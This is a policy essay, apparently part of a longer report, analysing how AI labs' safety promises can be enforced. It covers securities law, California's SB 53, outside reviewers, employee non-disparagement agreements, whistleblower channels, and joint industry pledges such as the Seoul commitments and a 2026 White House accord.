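A company that sells securities must not mislead investors about anything important to their decision. If it does, the Securities and Exchange Commission and investors who lost money can sue. Broad principles usually give them weak grounds for a suit. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after breaking the company's ethics code, shareholders sued because the company had promoted the code. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations. Judges would probably also treat a principle such as "universal prosperity" as an aspiration.

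A factual statement about a safety policy is riskier for the company than an aspiration. According to Zinner, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for automated research. That put a term from a voluntary safety policy into a statement to investors. If Anthropic had known facts that made the announcement misleading, it couldn't have dismissed it as an aspiration.

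Anthropic based the announcement partly on models it expected to build. US law protects many forecasts if the company adds specific warnings about what could go wrong, but it doesn't protect forecasts made in an initial public offering. Investors would also have to show that the statement affected their decision and cost them money. A lab could mislead everyone about a danger and still face no such claim if its shares kept rising, so securities law only partly substitutes for a safety law.

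### What a regulator could prove

OpenAI has published a vague promise and a precise one on the same subject. The vague one, in its Preparedness Framework, is not to deploy a High model until the model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The precise one, in its Frontier Governance Framework, is to rate each new model from tier one to tier three on four risks. Suppose California's attorney general suspected OpenAI of breaking both promises and sued under SB 53.

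Compliance with the tiers would be fairly easy to check. The attorney general would ask for the ratings, and if OpenAI had none, it would have failed to follow its framework. If OpenAI had ratings but hadn't published them, the state could point out that SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments carried out under the framework, including their results. OpenAI could answer that its results under the Preparedness Framework amount to the same thing. That argument might work for hacking, but it would be much harder to make for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

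To prove that OpenAI broke the other promise, the attorney general would have to show that the safeguards were insufficient, without a number to compare them to. OpenAI's experts would testify that they were sufficient. Even a disaster after the launch wouldn't settle the question, because unlikely harms sometimes happen. The state's best evidence would come from inside OpenAI. If the Safety Advisory Group had told the company's leadership in writing that the safeguards were too weak, and the leadership had released the model anyway, the state might win despite the promise's vague wording.

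Legal force helps most with promises that outsiders can't check, because the state can demand internal records. If a law like SB 53 had covered OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, a regulator could have asked for the team's yearly allocation, and OpenAI would have had to explain how it calculated the 20%.

The same two sentences would be less useful in a deception case. Few customers have heard of OpenAI's tiers, so the state would have trouble showing that a missing rating misled anyone. The state might have a better chance with the vague promise if OpenAI had told customers its safeguards were sufficient while its own staff believed they were not.

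### Why labs keep two sets of promises

If a lab can be sued for breaking a promise in one document but not in another, it has a reason to move its more demanding promises to the second. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it meets SB 53 through separate compliance documents. The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which makes labs follow their frameworks, and then wrote one that is easier to follow than its scaling policy.

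There is a reasonable case for two documents. A voluntary policy can include ambitious ideas that might fail, and staff can correct it quickly. If every sentence could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove most of the interesting ones, and outsiders would learn less about what the lab is trying to do. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes for the opposing view, thinks prescribing so little may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules.

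Labs that split their texts probably fear the $1 million penalty less than an official finding that they broke the law, which customers, investors and other states could then use against them. If so, raising the penalty alone might make the compliance documents even thinner.

OpenAI's compliance document, which contains the tiers, was in one respect the more definite of the two. SB 53 would allow OpenAI either to publish the ratings in future or to delete the tiers from the framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

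Keeping its scaling policy separate from its compliance document doesn't fully protect a lab. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk, and that rule isn't limited to the compliance document. If Anthropic described a safeguard in its scaling policy that it knew it wasn't using, the state could treat that as a false statement. A promise is harder to call false, unless the lab never meant to keep it.

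The state could also argue that the scaling policy is itself a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes Anthropic's policy well. Anthropic would answer that it has to follow only the document it published to comply with the law. The law's text doesn't clearly settle who is right. California could avoid the dispute by requiring each developer to identify every document it considers part of its framework.

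Gallagher proposes that someone other than the labs write the minimum standards. In the United States, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against. A similar body for AI could set a minimum for thresholds and safeguards, so labs would gain less from writing a thin framework. It would face the difficulty that Ball describes, but it could revise its standards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

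A lab could add a table to its voluntary policy that lists each commitment alongside the matching sentence in the compliance document and marks any commitment that has no match. Readers would then know which promises a court might enforce, and they would see if the lab kept moving promises out of that group.

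## Outside reviewers, employees and joint pledges

Courts and regulators can enforce only some of a lab's promises, and they usually get involved after something has gone wrong. Outside reviewers with access to the lab's systems, its employees, and competitors that have made the same promise can put pressure on it earlier and without a lawsuit.

### What a reviewer has to see

In an external review, people who don't depend on a lab assess its safety work. What they can find depends mostly on how much the lab lets them see.

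| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can find | What the reviewer will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public risk report | Weak arguments and missing subjects | Problems in the passages the lab cut |
| The uncut report | Cuts that mislead the public | False facts that the lab believes |
| Models, logs and staff | Failed tests, and safeguards that don't run | Whatever nobody recorded |

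In February 2026, Anthropic's first risk report did not disclose that the company's bioweapons filters were off for contractors, because Anthropic didn't know. To find out, a reviewer would have had to send test requests through the contractors' route or search the logs. Reviewers also need to see how a lab uses its models internally and how it makes decisions. A review of only the products on sale could miss a more capable model that staff have been using for months.

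### Anthropic's terms for reviewers

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises reviewers a nearly complete copy of the risk report. It may cut a passage only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the passage is sensitive. Reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture and size confidential, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The company asks them to judge its reasoning, list their disagreements and assess whether the cuts in the public version were reasonable. The last task is especially useful because readers of that version can't tell whether a missing paragraph mattered.

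The independence rules bar a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. The rule on income is less strict. Anthropic gives the example of excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on the company and others like it, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI labs could argue that it qualifies.

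Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. The policy doesn't specify who pays. METR has declined payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A nonprofit with generous donors can afford to decline payment, but most auditors can't. If a lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the lab happy. Labs could instead pay into a shared fund, and an independent body could assign a reviewer to each lab.

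The timing is the weakest part. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could appear up to 37 days after the board received the report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved already. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing reviews before the board considers a report, and may require this later. Until it does, reviewers' comments will rarely come in time to change a decision.

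Anthropic must hold a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report omits too much, which is good because an executive who wants to avoid a review can't overrule the others. But Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable. The Trust can request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

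About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would check, for example, whether the right people received a risk report, but not whether the report was correct. A lab should be able to pass such a modest test every year, so a failure would be informative. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result, but it should.

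### Where METR disagreed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sections on automated research are good examples of public disagreement. METR found too little support for the rating in the February 2026 report. It accepted the rating in the August report but thought the models might already have crossed the research threshold.

METR published the second review on 5 November, 83 days after the report and four days before the date on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A review that takes twelve weeks can improve the next report, but it comes too late for customers deciding whether to use the models it covers. Embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI and Anthropic have now let in, could be quicker because they don't have to wait for a report.

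Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to reply to a reviewer. A drafter could add a promise to publish a response to each objection within 30 days, stating what the lab will change or why it disagrees. The lab would still make the decision, but it couldn't wait for people to forget the objection.

### A standards body run by the labs

Each lab currently sets its own terms for outside reviewers, which makes the reviewers' findings hard to compare. In September 2026, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* described private talks among AI companies about a new safety body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, apparently under the name Standards Authority for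 Frontier AI.

Such a body could do a lot of good, because the labs understand the technology and could agree on what counts as an adequate test of a safeguard long before a legislature does. With a common standard, reviewers would also not have to interpret each lab's own phrases for sufficient protection.

The danger is that three companies will write standards they already meet. The private body that writes American accounting standards has the backing of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can punish listed companies that ignore them, but the labs' plan has no equivalent. Before relying on the new body, outsiders should find out whether people from outside the labs hold most of the votes, whether it can publish a finding that one of its founders failed to meet its standards, and whether it could still fund itself if that founder left. If the answer to all three is no, the body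 will be closer to a trade association.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees often know about a broken promise long before any reviewer does. Current and former OpenAI staff revealed that the company's Superalignment team never got the 20% of computing power it was promised, and they stayed anonymous partly because of agreements they had signed.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

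Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, except where it had also promised not to criticise the employee. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

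OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that may be because the clause worked. Employees who believed the threat would have kept quiet, so the clause could have done harm even though nobody lost equity. It also made OpenAI's other promises harder to check, because the people best placed to report a breach had the most to lose by speaking up.

Other labs had to examine their own contracts. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

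- stop banning or punishing criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them. In October it added a limit on such clauses to its policy. Under the current version, Anthropic may still offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause can't stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The right to disclose the clause matters because secrecy kept OpenAI's agreements in place for so long.

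Anthropic doesn't grant the last of the letter's requests. Former employees can criticise its safety work in public, but they may breach a duty of confidentiality if they use an unpublished test result to prove their point. This limit is reasonable because a lab can't let each employee decide which secrets to release. However, the public may hear a serious accusation without the evidence for it.

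### Internal channels and the law

An internal channel lets staff report a broken promise without going to a journalist. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and lets staff choose who receives them. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. The company must investigate, document what it finds and update the board every quarter, even on reports it couldn't confirm. It also promises to protect staff who use the channel from retaliation.

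Anthropic's policy requires that a board member be among the people who can receive a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who also approves risk reports and is harder for staff to accuse. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence. It also says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. A lab that wants outsiders to trust its reporting channel should publish at least the number of reports it receives each year and how many it confirms.

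A channel for staff to raise concerns doesn't help if managers ignore them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. If that is right, the problem was OpenAI's response, rather than staff being afraid to speak. A lab can guard against this by giving someone a deadline to answer each warning in writing, and by sending unanswered warnings to the board automatically.

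California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It also may not use a contract to stop them. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors and officers about reports at least every quarter.

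These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovered a disabled filter might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law could still help, because it protects employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large lab to ignore its own framework. The engineer would be safer reporting a breach of that framework than a breach of a voluntary policy. Neither law protects someone who goes straight to a newspaper. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

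### Four joint pledges

A joint pledge adds pressure from competitors and from the government that hosted the signing. The four pledges below range from a specific promise with a date to a set of values that no company has publicly signed.

| Pledge | Who made it | What they promised | Deadline | Fulfilment by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight in September, and Apple in 2024 | Eight things, including testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limits | None for most | Partial; an average of 52% on evidence up to the end of 2024 |
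| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, then four more | A published safety framework with thresholds | The Paris summit in February 2025 | Twelve of 20 |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Six companies | Safety controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No named signatories | Ten values | None | Nothing definite to fulfil |

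The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. California's law now covers some of those issues, including public reporting on the most capable models, but not others, such as watermarking. Companies could reasonably disagree about which of the eight commitments still apply, and no company has an obvious duty to announce when it thinks one has lapsed.

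#### Seoul: a promise with a date

The Seoul pledge is the easiest to check, because a company either has a published framework or doesn't. Twelve of the twenty signers have published one (ten of the original sixteen and two of the four that signed later). Seven of the twelve did so around the Paris deadline, though xAI published only a draft then and didn't finish it until August 2025.

The deadline evidently got companies to write a framework if they were willing but hadn't got round to it. It had no visible effect on the others after it passed. Mistral, for instance, has been criticized for not having a framework but hasn't had to leave the pledge.

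Each signer of the Seoul pledge also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company define its thresholds and consider many factors in doing so. That is a fair reading, but it means that even the strictest sentence in a joint pledge may require little when each signer defines the terms.

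#### The White House accord: dates without terms

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

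*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Each lab should have controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an external auditor should verify that they work, and an independent board committee should oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. Deutscher notes that the companies already did several of these things.

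The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

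By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

With six companies and five items, an outsider will have 30 things to check by February. Only 24 of them can clearly fail, because one item only requires each company to "aim" to hold a meeting, which a company can meet without holding one. The September reports list xAI and the December statement lists SpaceX, but they count as the same signer because SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026.

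The auditor requirement is the most valuable item on the published list and the least defined. Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The list also has no rules on independence, access or publication. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a consultancy on 30 December and showing it two documents. Each company should name its auditor and publish who chose it, what it may see and whether it may publish an unfavourable report. Anthropic would go far beyond what the accord requires if it applied its existing terms for reviewers to its auditor.

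Reactions to the accord depended partly on what people compared it with. Londono (2026) sees it as a path to a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs will reduce the harm.

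Pascal is right that the accord doesn't punish anyone, but even a weak pledge can change a company that was doing very little, and the accord will probably affect those companies most. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024, so the January meeting should be easy for OpenAI. A signer that has never had an outside auditor or a board committee for AI safety will have to hire one and set up the other.

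#### The Dumfries House Principles: contributors, not signatories

In September 2026, King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. Constantin (2026) summarises them in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. Among other things, the principles call for caution with the most advanced AI, for AI that benefits both people and nature, and for humans to remain answerable when the stakes are highest.

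News reports differ on what the companies did. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes them only as developed with the companies.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the organiser's own announcement, supports the more cautious version. It describes people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies as participants who contributed to the principles. It has no list of signatories and doesn't mention any company agreeing to follow the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, says in it that "we welcome" them, which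 doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

Nobody should therefore accuse one of these companies of breaking the Dumfries House Principles, or credit it with signing them. The Ditchley Foundation presents them as values and limits for judging choices, and they may help people drafting firmer commitments. A lab that wants to be bound by one of the principles could copy it into its own and say what it will do and by when.

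### What a joint pledge adds and costs

Assessors can compare companies directly when the companies have made the same commitments. Sixteen companies made the same eight commitments to the White House, so Wang and colleagues could score them all on the same questions. The Seoul pledge likewise gave assessors a list of companies that should have a framework, which made a missing framework easy to notice. If each company had made its own promise, assessors would first have had to argue about whether the promises were comparable.

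A joint pledge can also ease a lab's worry that it will be the only one taking precautions. Many precautions put a lab at less of a disadvantage if its competitors take them too, and a signature is some evidence that they will, though fairly weak evidence when nobody checks. The accord would help more if its auditors reported on the same questions at all six companies, because each lab could then see whether the others were keeping the pledge.

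A single signer also can't rewrite a joint pledge. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the Trust, to drop its promise to pause, but it can't delete a sentence from the Seoul pledge. It can still ignore or reinterpret the sentence, and critics can compare its actions with the original text.

The main drawback of a joint pledge is that the least willing signer sets the level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs discuss how long to test a new model before using it widely inside the company. Two would accept 30 days, one 20, one 10 and one none. If all five have to agree on one number, the pledge will require no days of testing. If the organisers leave out the last lab, they can get 10 days from the other four, but those four then have to worry about the one that didn't sign. Vague wording is a common way to get every lab to sign, since all five could promise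 "appropriate" testing without changing what they do.

A weak joint pledge can lower a stricter lab's own standard. A lab willing to wait 30 days may find it hard to justify the wait to investors when the industry has agreed on 10. To prevent this, the signers should describe the joint number as a minimum, and each should publish its own number next to it.

Organisers could also borrow a device from treaties, which often take effect only once enough countries have joined. In the example, a promise to wait 20 days could take effect once any three labs have accepted it. Three labs would accept 20 days, so the promise would take effect, and none of them would risk waiting alone. Labs would need advice on competition law first, even though the promise is about safety.

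Governments that host these pledges could do more after companies sign. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, could publish a yearly list of which signers had kept their promises, and remove any company more than a year late from the pledge. Mistral would then have to publish a framework or explain why it had left, and the twelve companies that published one would get more credit for having signed.
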